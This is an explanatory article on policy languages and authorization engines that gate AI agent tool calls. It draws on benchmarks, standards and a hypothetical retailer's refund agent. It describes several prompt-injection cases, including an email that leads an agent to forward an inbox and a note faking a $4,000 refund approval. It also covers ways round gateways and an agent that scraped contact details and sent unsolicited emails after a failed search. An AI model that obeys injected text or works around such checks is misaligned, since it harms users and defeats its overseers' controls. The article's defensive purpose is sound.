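# Policy languages and authorization engines for AI agent actions

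## How a tool call becomes a request for permission

An AI agent is a language model connected to software functions, called tools, that let it read email, query a database or move money. An authorization engine is a program that checks a description of a proposed action against written rules and returns allow or deny. Operating systems, databases and cloud services have used such engines for decades to control what people and programs may do. Developers now also place them between agents and their tools, so that a call to a payment function, for example, runs only if a rule permits it. The set of rules, called the policy, is usually written in a small dedicated language, such as Cedar or Rego, that a machine can evaluate the same way every time.

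### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program, which *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, turns that text into action. At each step, the harness gives the model the user's request and a record of earlier calls and their results. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names one function and gives a value for each of its arguments. After a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the record and starts the next step.

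*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents the agent loop as a short algorithm. Let o₀ be the user's query, A the agent and E the environment in which the tools run. At step i the agent produces cᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁). If cᵢ is a tool call, the environment returns a new observation oᵢ = E(cᵢ); if not, the task is over. A cap on the number of steps ensures that every run ends. An authorization check changes one line of the algorithm. The harness computes E(cᵢ) only if the policy allows cᵢ, and otherwise returns a refusal as oᵢ, which the agent can read and work around at the next step.

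A hypothetical retailer has a customer-support agent with three tools: `get_order(order)`, `process_refund(order, amount)` and `send_email(to, body)`. Under the retailer's one refund rule, the agent may refund up to $500, within 90 days of purchase, on the current customer's own orders. The two limits are illustrative and follow sample policies in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, in which AWS explains the design of its own product.

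### Why a prompt cannot enforce the rule

The easiest way to impose the refund rule is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. A good model will usually comply, but a control over money should be more reliable than that. An instruction in the prompt can fail in two quite different ways.

The model may simply make a mistake, such as misreading a date, mixing up two customers, or improvising when something gets in its way. In a case described by Tiffany et al., a web-browsing agent that nobody had attacked got a "not found" during a search, then scraped the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

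The other is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads lead it to act against its user's wishes. A model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of a database record as one stream of text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. At the retailer, a delivery note returned by `get_order` could include a claim that a manager has approved a $4,000 refund.

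Shi and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, which includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack. One of the twenty emails the agent then reads contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent does so, then posts the summary. The user gets the result they wanted and may never notice the theft.

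Among the ten models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, partly because the weaker ones were bad at all tasks, including the attacker's. Those models are long out of date, but Tiffany and colleagues still describe state-of-the-art safeguards as vulnerable in 2026. AWS concludes that developers should treat the model as an untrusted actor and put the control at the point where software acts on the model's output. AWS has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that does this, but the reasoning is sound even without the product.

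The tool call is a good place for a check because its format is fixed. A model can phrase its intention to refund an order in many ways, but the call always has the same name and the same typed arguments. Comparing a refund amount of 120 with a limit of 500 gives the same result however the model arrived at 120. Free-text arguments are harder to check. A rule can compare the `to` field of `send_email` with an address on file, but it can do much less with the text in `body`.

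### The reference monitor

The idea of checking every access at a single point is more than fifty years old. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied the problem of shared computers whose users did not all hold the same security clearance. The panel worried about malicious users who were authorized to use the machine, because defenses against outsiders would not stop them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. A hijacked agent resembles that malicious user because it uses legitimate access to do what an outsider chooses.

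Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it; if some programs are exempt from the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. GCOS III suspended its memory check while most of its supervisor code ran, and with supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

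A rule in a system prompt meets none of the three requirements, so it does worse than GCOS III. Injected text can override it, nothing guarantees that the model applies it on any given call, and no one can exhaustively analyse a large neural network. A separate engine with a page of rules can meet all three, but only if the agent has no way round it. If the support agent also holds a password for the payment system, or has a tool that runs arbitrary commands, it can issue refunds without the engine checking them, however good the rules are.

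Anderson also stated that the concept assumes the system has already identified every user with certainty, an assumption that matters a great deal for agents.

### The path of one request

Modern systems split the reference monitor into parts that already appear in the data-flow diagram of OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002), an early standard for access rules. An enforcement point intercepts the action and carries out the decision. A decision point evaluates the request against the policy and returns allow or deny. An attribute source supplies facts the rules need, and a policy store holds the rules.

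Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, standardize the messages between enforcement point and decision point, so that a company can replace one without rebuilding the other. A request has a subject (the principal, meaning the party that makes the request or on whose behalf someone makes it), an action, a resource and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. Suppose customer 204 has logged in and wants $120 back on order 8841, bought 30 days ago. The model proposes `process_refund(order=8841, amount=120)`, and the request might look like this:

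```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "customer", "id": "204",
                "properties": { "via": "support-agent" } },
  "action":   { "name": "process_refund",
                "properties": { "amount": 120 } },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "8841" },
  "context":  { "time": "2026-10-07T14:05:00Z" }
}
```

1. The enforcement point holds the call, adds the customer's identity and the current time, and sends the request.
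2. The decision point applies the refund rule from the policy store. To do so it needs to know who placed order 8841 and when.
3. The attribute source, here the retailer's order database, returns customer 204 and a date 30 days back.
4. The decision point tests the three conditions. The owner matches, 120 is no more than 500 and 30 is no more than 90, so it returns `true`.
5. The enforcement point runs the refund, and the result goes back to the model.

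Some deployments follow a different order. Gazitt and colleagues note that many engines are stateless and require the enforcement point to collect every relevant attribute beforehand and send it with the request. The decision is still made the same way. Guidance by Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues (2019) for the US standards agency NIST describes it as evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the environment against policy.

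An answer of `false` means the call must not proceed. The response can include a reason, which helps the agent try something permitted instead.

Under default deny, the engine refuses any call that no rule mentions. Shi and colleagues use this convention, as does AWS, whose gateway (a server between agent and tools) blocks everything until a policy allows it. In the to-do list case above, no rule allows `send_email`, so the theft fails even though nobody foresaw it. The standard by Gazitt and colleagues also refuses a call when an error occurs, because a failed evaluation counts as `false`.

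A drawback of this convention is that the support agent cannot look up an order with only the refund rule in place, because `get_order` needs its own allow rule. Still, a forgotten permission leads to a failed task and a complaint, whereas a forgotten prohibition under the opposite convention can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

### Which parts of the request deserve trust

The JSON above looks uniform, but its values have very different origins.

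| Value | Origin | Can the model alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 204 | Signed identity token | No |
| Tool name, order number, amount | The model's tool call | Yes |
| Owner and date of the order | Retailer's database | No |
| Current time | Enforcement point's clock | No |

When the customer logs in, the login service issues a token, commonly a JSON Web Token, which is a short list of facts about the user with a cryptographic signature. Changing a single character invalidates the signature. The harness passes the token directly to the enforcement point, so the model never writes it. AWS also notes that the model cannot hallucinate or manipulate a claim in the token, whereas the arguments of the call come from the model and may hold anything. Only the token can therefore establish who is asking. If the retailer had designed the tool as `process_refund(customer, order, amount)` and checked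 ownership against the `customer` argument, an injected note could supply the right name for any order in the database, and the check would pass.

The amount also comes from the model, and yet the engine can test it safely. The number it checks is the number the tool will pay, so a false value gains an attacker nothing. A date is different, because it is a claim about the past. AWS's sample 90-day rule reads the order date from the tool's input, the part of the request that the model fills in. A model that gives a wrong date, by mistake or under injection, gets past that rule unless the refund tool checks the date again. Looking the date up by order number closes the hole. (The same samples show how easily rule and description drift apart. The code permits refunds below $500 and the text says that it denies those over $500, which leaves a refund of exactly $500 denied by the code and unmentioned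 by the text.)

Even when the fields are trustworthy, the engine can allow a refund that nobody requested. This happens if an injected note steers the agent to a different recent order by the same customer, because every condition still holds.

### How researchers test agents and defences

Two measures recur in the research. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Task success is the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes, and a fall in it shows how much a defence interferes with those tasks. Neither measure is very informative alone, because an engine that refuses every call reduces both to zero.

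Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo to test how well agents resist injected instructions. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks in all. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in its environment gave 629 security cases. In one bank example, the user wants a bill paid while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to their own account. The injected text sits where an outsider could plausibly write and where the agent has to read to do its job. Ordinary code checks the final state to see whose goal the agent met, because a language model used as the scorer might also be misled by the injection. The set has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations. A low attack success rate covers only the attacks that someone tried. Debenedetti and colleagues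 warn that it is very easy to build a defence that stops a specific attack but fails against one adapted to that defence.

The closest match to the retailer is τ²-bench, a test of customer service. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays the customer, and the agent must solve the customer's problem within a policy written in plain language. The test has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In telecom, the customer can act too, for instance by switching off airplane mode. For retail and airline, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes two conditions for success: the database must end up correct, and the agent must have told the customer everything essential. The simulated customers are a weak point. Barres and colleagues report that they had a 40% error rate in the retail domain of the original τ-bench, with 12% critical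 errors, which is reason enough to ignore small differences between retail scores.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks spanning 32 applications and 604 tools. Agents reach most of the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for discovering and calling tools. Tasks take around 20 turns on average. One asks the agent to collect homework from email, run each student's program and enter grades in the course system, using only each student's latest submission. Scripts check the final state. The best model at launch completed 38.6% of the tasks, though this 2025 result is a poor guide to current models. The instructions are deliberately vague, so the agent has to work out details such as the expected format from what it finds during the task. This makes it hard to write rules in advance, especially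 since a single wrongful refusal in a long chain of calls can make the whole task fail.

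## Where the permission check is placed

Anderson's reference monitor was designed to sit inside one machine. An agent's tool call usually crosses several programs, and often several companies, before it takes effect. The retailer's refund starts as text from a model, passes through the harness and perhaps a gateway, reaches the server that offers `process_refund`, and ends as a new row in the payment database. A developer can put an enforcement point at any of these stops. The location affects which facts are available to the check and which calls bypass it, even if the written rule stays the same.

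### Five places for one check

| Enforcement point | Information it has | Who controls it | Calls that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent program | Conversation, arguments, user's login | The agent's developer | Calls from other agents, or from code that runs outside the hook |
| Proxy on the model's traffic | Conversation, tool list, proposed arguments | The company's platform team | Calls the harness makes without the model, or with a model it reaches directly |
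| MCP gateway | User's token, tool name, arguments | The platform or security team | Direct connections to tool servers, and tools on the agent's own machine |
| Tool server | Arguments, the record itself, the token if someone forwards it | The tool's owner, sometimes an outside company | Direct use of the database or API behind it |
| Database or API | The current record and the account that connects | The owner of the data | None that touch its own data |

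A hook is a function that the harness runs just before each tool call. It has the most context about the task because it can read the whole conversation and check, for example, whether the customer ever asked for a refund. But it runs in the same program as the agent, so if the agent can execute code or edit its own configuration, the hook does not meet Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof. AWS also says that hard-coded checks in agent or tool code are more robust than prompts but become difficult to audit once they are spread across many tools and services.

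The permission check can run in a proxy between the harness and the model. LiteLLM is a common one. The harness sends a list of available tools with every request to the model, so the proxy can remove the forbidden ones before forwarding the request. *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* (Baran, 2026) explains that a simple gate cannot do this. Baran writes for Cerbos, which sells an authorization engine. However, the proxy can check only the tool call that the model proposes, and a faulty harness may later execute something else.

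By default, an MCP client connects directly to each tool server, so there is no shared place to enforce policy. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) gives this as one reason to use a gateway, which presents many servers to the agent as a single endpoint. The gateway applies the same rules to every agent that uses it, so the agents don't need their own authorization code. However, it normally receives only the call, without the conversation that led to it or the records the call refers to. For example, it may receive an order number but not the details of the order.

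Ownership and the 90-day limit are easiest to check in the tool server, because it has to load the order anyway. However, an outside company may run the server, and the retailer can hardly rely on that company to enforce the retailer's spending limit.

The database is the last place to check permissions. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a data-query agent with checks at several levels. A program at the gateway checks the user's token and issues a new one limited to that user's tenant (the customer organization the user belongs to). The tool server queries with those narrow credentials, and the data service filters rows and columns by user, so a bug in the tool server need not expose another user's records. This works only if the user's identity reaches the database. Many applications connect through one shared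 account, and then a row filter cannot distinguish customer 204 from anyone else. If two $80 refunds on a $120 order arrive at once, separate checks at any earlier point may both pass, but a database transaction can refuse the second refund.

### One refund through Amazon's gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its policy engine stores rules written in Cedar, AWS's policy language, and applies them at the gateway. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a $450 refund under a rule that lets the user `refund-agent` call the refund tool for amounts below $500.

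1. **Interception.** The harness sends the gateway an MCP message that names the tool and its arguments, along with the user's token. The gateway holds the message.
2. **Building the request.** The gateway takes the principal, `user-123`, from the token and attaches the token's other claims to it as tags. The tool name becomes the action, and the arguments go into the context. The resource is the gateway itself.
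3. **Evaluation.** The engine compares the request with every applicable policy. The principal is a logged-in user, the action and gateway match, the username is `refund-agent`, and 450 is less than 500.
4. **Decision.** One permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, so the answer is ALLOW and the gateway calls the tool. At $600 no rule would match, and the call would never reach the tool.
5. **Log.** The service records the decision in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring system, where, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, security and compliance teams can audit it.

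In the second step, the resource is the gateway, so order 12345 is only text in the context. The engine has no owner or purchase date to test, and the username in the token is the refund agent's, not a customer's. Under this sample rule alone, the agent could refund any customer's order in payments of under $500 each. The amount limit belongs at the gateway, but a downstream system still has to check ownership, or the engine has to be given the missing facts.

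AgentCore can also run the engine in log-only mode, which records decisions but lets every call through. Before turning on enforcement, a team can use this mode to find rules that would refuse legitimate calls.

Even with enforcement on, the policy does not cover everything an MCP server can offer. Besides tools, a server can offer prompts, which are reusable templates, and resources, which are data for an agent to read. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that the gateway always allows requests for both. If the retailer published customer files as MCP resources rather than through a tool such as `get_order`, the policy would not cover them.

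### Removing tools from the list

An agent first requests the list of tools. To leave out those that the user can never call, the gateway has to evaluate rules that refer to a call's arguments before any call has been proposed. Cedar handles this through partial evaluation, which evaluates as much of a rule as the known values permit and leaves the rest as a formula.

Let u be the username and x the refund amount. AWS's sample rule is then

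allow(u, x) = (u = "refund-agent") ∧ (x < 500).

For `refund-agent`, the first condition is true, so the rule reduces to x < 500. Some amounts satisfy that, so the tool stays on the list. For a user called `intern`, the first condition is false, so the rule is false for every x. If no other rule permits the call, the gateway leaves the tool out. In general, the gateway lists a tool for u if allow(u, x) holds for some x. A particular call to a listed tool, such as a $600 refund, can still be denied.

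*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) uses a simpler filter. Each agent has a token containing its role, a file maps roles to permitted attributes, and the proxy returns only tools whose attributes match. This avoids reasoning about unknown arguments.

A shorter tool list has benefits apart from security. The model does not plan around a refund tool it has never seen or waste turns retrying it, and it has less text to read. *GatewayBench* (2026), a test of MCP gateways, found that when a gateway passes on every tool from every server, token use grows roughly in line with the number of tools.

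An agent can still try to call a tool that has been removed from its list, because injected text can supply the tool's name and a harness may have kept an old list. AWS's claim that an agent cannot attempt to invoke a tool it doesn't know exists is therefore too strong, and Baran is right to rely on the check on each call. Silently removing a tool can also mislead customers, because an agent that cannot see a refund tool may say that refunds are impossible when it should have brought in a colleague.

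### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, still in public preview in April 2026, also checks calls between an MCP client and its tool servers. Developers can write the rules in YAML, Rego or Cedar, and each check can allow the call, deny it or require approval.

The toolkit also checks the text around a call. Before the model reads a tool's description, a scanner looks for hidden instructions and for names that imitate a trusted tool. After the call, another step checks the tool's response for injected instructions or stolen data. These scans look for suspicious patterns in free text, so they are less certain than a check that compares a number with a limit.

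To show the need for the toolkit, Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against an agent with only written safety instructions, and reports a policy violation rate of 26.67%. This internal test measures the instructions the toolkit is meant to supplement, so it doesn't show how many attacks get past the toolkit itself. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit judges each call alone and does not detect a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls.

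In June 2026 Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification. *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (Microsoft, 2026) presents it as a common standard for controls at five points in an agent's run: input, model, state, tool execution and output. This moves the check back towards the agent program, where more of the conversation is available. Microsoft calls the control logic deterministic, but it includes LLM judges, which are language models that decide whether an action is acceptable. These judges can give different verdicts on the same action, even though the specification can fix when they run.

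### A standard question for the decision point

The Authorization API by Gazitt and colleagues does not specify where the enforcement point must be, so any component that intercepts the call can use the API to query a decision point. The standard comes from AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation. *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (Jordan, 2026) reports its approval on January 12, 2026, by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions. As a final specification, it is closed to further revision.

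It also leaves open how a tool call turns into a subject, an action and a resource. Two gateways could translate `process_refund(order=8841, amount=120)` differently and need different rules for it. A companion proposal called COAZ (for "compatible with OpenID AuthZEN") addresses this. Its first draft, *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), has each tool publish a mapping alongside its description. For example, `get_customer` takes a customer number and a case number. Its mapping takes the user from the access token, makes the customer record the resource, and puts the agent's identity and the case number in the context. The decision point can then check whether the user, through this agent, may read this customer's record. A tool that copies a file needs two checks, one for reading the source and one for writing to the destination.

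The same draft allows the enforcement point to be a gateway or the MCP server. If it is the server, the server receives the call and the token, builds the request from the mapping, and runs the tool only if the decision point permits it. The retailer's server could first look up order 8841 and add its owner and date to the request, which AgentCore's sample request lacks.

Letting a tool's supplier describe how others should check the tool is risky, because a dishonest server could publish a mapping that makes a sensitive record look harmless. According to Baran, the MCP version of COAZ treats everything a client or server declares as untrusted, except the user's verified identity, and forbids policies from granting privileges based on untrusted declarations.

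COAZ is not finished. In March 2026, Auto De Medeiros (2026) told the working group in *Updated COAZ proposal* that the proposal purposely avoided standard action names and resource types for MCP, which some members wanted. The group adopted COAZ as an official draft in June. By the end of July it had become two drafts, a general framework and a binding for MCP. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) say in *Getting Cozy with COAZ* that the binding includes a default mapping for every MCP method. Both drafts still have to pass two rounds of ratification, so a company that builds on them now should expect changes.

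### Ways round the gateway, and checks that disagree

A gateway can only check traffic that passes through it. A support agent with its own payment password can issue refunds without going through the gateway, and the gateway's log would show none of them. MCP also lets a tool server run as a local process that exchanges messages directly with the agent, so a gateway elsewhere on the network never receives those messages. Microsoft lists unregistered MCP servers among the risks its toolkit only partly covers.

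Two measures close most of these routes. The network can block the agent's machine from connecting to anything except the gateway, and the payment service can refuse any credential except the one the gateway or tool server holds. Baran cites guidance from CoSAI, an industry group on AI security, that goes further and requires a check at each hop and again at the final tool, API or data system. That is good advice for anything that moves money, but it means that several checks have to agree.

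A policy rule can fail because it misspells a tool's name. AWS documentation spells the refund tool `RefundTool__process_refund` on one page, with two underscores in the middle, and `RefundTool___process_refund` on another, with three. A permit rule with the wrong spelling matches nothing, so default deny blocks the refund. A forbid rule with the wrong spelling also matches nothing, so the refund goes through if a broader rule permits it. Renaming an argument can cause similar trouble. Baran recommends denying any call that lacks an attribute the rule needs, so that the mistake blocks calls instead of allowing them unnoticed.

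Limits also drift apart. If the gateway permits refunds up to $500 and the tool server has an older limit of $300, a $400 refund passes the first check and fails the second. No money is lost, but the gateway's log shows an approved refund that was never issued. A rule that neither side checks is more dangerous. The gateway team may leave the 90-day rule to the server team because the server has the order date, while the server team assumes the gateway handles policy.

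Tulshibagwale and Olivier call it redundant for both a gateway and a server to consult the decision point. They are right if both would send the same facts. But when the server can add the order record, the second check is worthwhile because the decision point has more information to use.

### What happens after a denial

After a refusal, the harness can stop the task, ask a person, or give the refusal to the model and let it try another way. AgentCore's response suits the last option because it returns the refusal as a tool result marked as an error, with a short explanation such as that no policy applied to the request. The COAZ binding for MCP instead returns a denial as a protocol error, which Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards* favors over a soft signal that the client could ignore. Both designs block the call at the enforcement point, but the choice affects what the model learns about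 the refusal.

Explaining why a call was denied can keep a legitimate task from failing. If a customer wants a $600 refund and the agent receives only "denied", it has to guess whether the order number was wrong or the service was down. If it also learns that refunds of $500 or more need a supervisor, it can say so and pass the case on. But an agent under an attacker's influence could respond to the same explanation by trying two refunds of $300, and a stateless policy, which evaluates each call alone, might allow both.

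The standard by Gazitt and colleagues offers a way to limit the exposure by letting a decision carry separate reasons for different readers. In their example, the administrator gets the number of the failed policy, while the user is told only that they have insufficient privileges. A deployment can keep the detailed reason in its log and give the model enough information to hand the case over.

Nick Davis of Okta, an identity company, says that agents currently respond to a policy boundary by working around it "in increasingly complex ways". His remark appears in an OpenID Foundation announcement (2026) without any data, and Okta sells products in this area. The web agent that scraped a site owner's contact details after a failed search did behave this way, but one case doesn't show how common the behavior is.

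The announcement concerns another AuthZEN draft, by McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, which standardizes the route to a human. Take the $600 refund again:

1. The decision point returns `false`, with a note that the refusal is open to appeal until a stated time.
2. The enforcement point submits an access request and receives a task handle, an identifier it can use to ask about progress.
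3. The agent does other work or shuts down. A supervisor decides minutes or days later.
4. After approval, the enforcement point puts the question to the decision point again, and only a fresh `true` releases the refund.

The second evaluation is important because the customer's account may have been frozen in the meantime, and an old approval should not override that. An approval must also cover the action the supervisor saw. The draft ties the approval to the subject, action and resource, and to any context values that the decision point has marked as relevant. If the refund amount is passed in the context but not marked, approval of a $600 refund is not tied to that amount.

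AWS warns of approval fatigue when human review becomes the main control. A supervisor who gets a request every few minutes will soon approve requests without reading them. Human approval works best for a few consequential actions, with ordinary rules covering the rest.

### What a remote check costs in time

The permission check itself takes very little time. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) timed the toolkit on a desktop-class processor and found a median overhead of 0.07 ms per action, with 99% of actions at or below 0.42 ms. Writing a tamper-evident log took most of the median time, and evaluating the policy took under 0.01 ms. Everything ran in one process without a network. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports 0.006 to 0.030 ms for a decision at a gateway on a separate host, but this also excludes the time to reach the gateway.

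Checking permissions in a sidecar, which is a separate process on the same machine, adds a short local call. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) measured a median of 0.39 ms over 100 local HTTP calls between an MCP client and server. Those calls included no authorization check, but the figure is a fair estimate of the transport delay. From typical network delays, the paper also estimates a median of 30 ms for a server elsewhere in the same cloud region and 62 ms for one behind a proxy. The one remote lookup that *aiAuthZ* cites, from a different system, took 53 ms.

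If a remote check adds about 60 ms, a task with 20 tool calls takes 1.2 seconds longer. Few users would notice, since *Prompts Don't Protect* puts a single model response at between half a second and 30 seconds. A badly designed gateway adds far more delay than the check. In *GatewayBench*, gateways that only forward calls averaged about 0.6 seconds for the whole tool call. Enkrypt's time rose from 2.6 to 5.4 seconds as the number of tools grew, because it returned long lists of servers and tools each time the agent searched.

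## Permissions by role, by attribute and by relationship

AWS's sample gateway rule caps the refund amount but does not check who placed the order. To check that, the engine needs the order record, and the policy needs a way to express "the customer's own orders". The three main models of access control handle this differently. Role-based control attaches permissions to job functions, attribute-based control compares facts about the request, and relationship-based control looks for a chain of recorded links between the principal and the resource.

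### Roles

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, start with a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P. Two relations connect them:

- UA ⊆ U × R records which users hold which roles.
- PA ⊆ P × R records which permissions belong to which roles.

A user opens a session s and activates some of the roles they hold, written roles(s). The session has permission p if at least one active role carries it:

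allow(s, p) ⇔ (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s).

The paper treats users as human beings for simplicity but says the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) keeps both relations and builds permissions from pairs of an operation and an object, such as `process_refund` and order 8841.

Roles save a lot of work when many people do the same job. If 50 clerks each need eight tools, granting each clerk each tool directly takes 400 entries, while a shared role takes 58, one for each clerk and one for each tool. Adding another clerk takes one entry instead of eight.

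Sessions also let a supervisor's agent run with only an order-reading role active, even though the supervisor also holds a refund role. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, the user chooses which roles to activate. For an agent, the harness should choose, because injected text could cause the model to activate the refund role. The NIST proposal adds separation of duty, which can forbid a user from having two conflicting roles active at once. The retailer could apply it to the roles for requesting and approving refunds, although an employee who ran two agents under separate identities would bypass this control.

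The refund rule fits this model badly. A role can determine whether the support agent may call `process_refund` at all, but the model treats a permission as an uninterpreted symbol. If the retailer defines a permission called "refund up to $500", other code has to check whether a given call falls under it. UA and PA also cannot express the requirement that the user must be the order's owner.

### Why roles multiply

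The retailer may accept that a clerk's role covers every order, because it has only a few dozen clerks and knows who they are. The same role is riskier for an agent that talks to every customer, because instructions injected into one conversation could lead the agent to refund another customer's order.

To confine the agent with roles alone, the retailer needs one role per customer. The role `support-204` would carry permission to refund customer 204's orders. The agent would hold all such roles, and the harness would activate one per conversation. For 10,000 customers with 20 orders each, the totals are:

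- Access by customer: 10,000 roles, with 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 role-permission pairs.
- Access by single order: 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 roles.

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) uses the common name for this, "role explosion", and describes the resulting roles as ad hoc and limited in membership. Here the agent is the only member of each role, so grouping saves no work. The 90-day limit means that permissions must also be withdrawn as orders age. If the 200,000 orders span two years, that adds about 270 withdrawals a day.

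### Attributes

An attribute is a name with a value, such as an owner or a date. Hu and colleagues define attribute-based access control as using a policy to decide each request from the attributes of the subject and the object and from environment conditions.

Let s be the subject, a the action, o the resource and e the environment. The refund rule becomes a single predicate:

allow(s, a, o, e) =
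(a.name = `process_refund`)
∧ (o.owner = s.id)
∧ (a.amount ≤ 500)
∧ (e.now − o.date ≤ 90 days)

The condition o.owner = s.id replaces all 10,000 roles. It compares two values without naming any customer, so it also covers someone who opens an account tomorrow. Hu and colleagues consider handling such unanticipated users one of the model's main benefits. They describe access lists and roles as, in some ways, special cases of the model, with access lists using only the attribute "identity" and roles using only the attribute "role". The retailer can keep its role for the support agent by adding a condition to the predicate.

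A plain predicate works poorly when permission depends on a chain of links, because it can only compare the values it receives. Suppose the retailer files disputed orders in folders, shares folders with teams, and lets teams contain other teams. An employee may read an order if one of her teams can view its folder or any folder above it. The enforcement point would have to send all the employee's teams, including those she belongs to through other teams, along with every folder in the chain and the teams allowed to view each. To assemble that request, it would have to do most of the authorization work itself.

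The retailer could copy the list of permitted readers onto every order instead. But if a folder holds 50,000 orders, adding one person to a team means updating 50,000 lists.

Some languages for attribute rules have a built-in way to follow links. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes the condition `principal in resource.readers`, which searches upward through nested groups. The application still has to give the engine the relevant part of the group hierarchy for each decision.

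### Relationships

Relationship-based control stores links between users and objects. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that hundreds of Google services, including Drive, Calendar and YouTube, use to decide who may do what. The system stores each link as a tuple of the form `object#relation@user`. For example, `order:8841#viewer@user:alice` makes Alice a viewer of order 8841. The last part can also name a set, such as `team:returns#member`, which means everyone in the returns team.

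A check asks whether user U belongs to a set x, such as the viewers of an order. Without any further rules, the definition is recursive:

CHECK(U, x) = there is a tuple x@U, or there is a tuple x@y for which CHECK(U, y) holds.

A user has permission if a path leads from the user to the object. Applications can add rewrite rules that apply to every object of a type, such as a rule that the viewers of an order include the viewers of its parent folder.

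Suppose Alice works in the returns team and her assistant, agent A7, wants to read order 8841. The store contains these tuples, in slightly simplified notation:

```
order:8841#parent@folder:disputes
folder:disputes#viewer@team:returns#member
team:returns#member@user:alice#agent
user:alice#agent@agent:a7
```

1. The enforcement point asks whether `agent:a7` is a viewer of `order:8841`. No tuple says so directly.
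2. The rewrite rule sends the engine to the parent folder, `folder:disputes`. The question is now whether A7 is a viewer of that folder.
3. The folder's viewers are the members of `team:returns`, so the engine looks for A7 among them.
4. The team's members include the set `user:alice#agent`, meaning any agent of Alice's.
5. The last tuple puts A7 in that set. The path is complete and the answer is `true`.

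Deleting the last tuple revokes A7's access without affecting Alice's. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* recommends this kind of explicit, revocable link over copying the user's permissions to the agent. However, Alice's own membership is a separate tuple. If an administrator deletes only that tuple when she changes teams, A7 can still read the folder. This is one reason to require that both the agent and its user pass the check.

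A refusal can take more work than an approval, because the engine has to rule out every path. Deeply nested groups are especially slow to search, so Zanzibar keeps an index of which groups lie inside which, directly or indirectly. To decide whether a user belongs to group G, it checks whether any of the user's direct groups is among the groups inside G. The index makes updates more work, since one changed tuple can cause tens of thousands of changes to it.

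### When permissions are out of date

Google stores copies of Zanzibar's data in more than 30 locations, and a nearby copy can be a few seconds behind. This can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob's access to a folder, then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. If a permission check uses data from before the removal, Bob can read the new documents.

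Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie:

1. When Charlie is about to save the new content, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may. This check always uses the latest data, and the reply includes a zookie that encodes the time.
2. The application stores the zookie with the content.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the zookie with its question.
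4. Zanzibar may answer from any copy at least as recent as the zookie. Alice removed Bob earlier than that, so every such copy includes the removal.

In symbols, T(removal) < T(new content) ≤ T(check). Always reading the latest data would also work, but every check would require slow communication between distant data centers.

The zookie protects new content, but it does not make every revocation immediate. An old document carries an old zookie, so Bob might still be able to open it for a short while after his removal, which is long enough for an agent to make several calls. The retailer can reasonably tolerate this delay when an agent reads an order, but it should check refunds against the latest data, as Zanzibar does whenever someone changes content.

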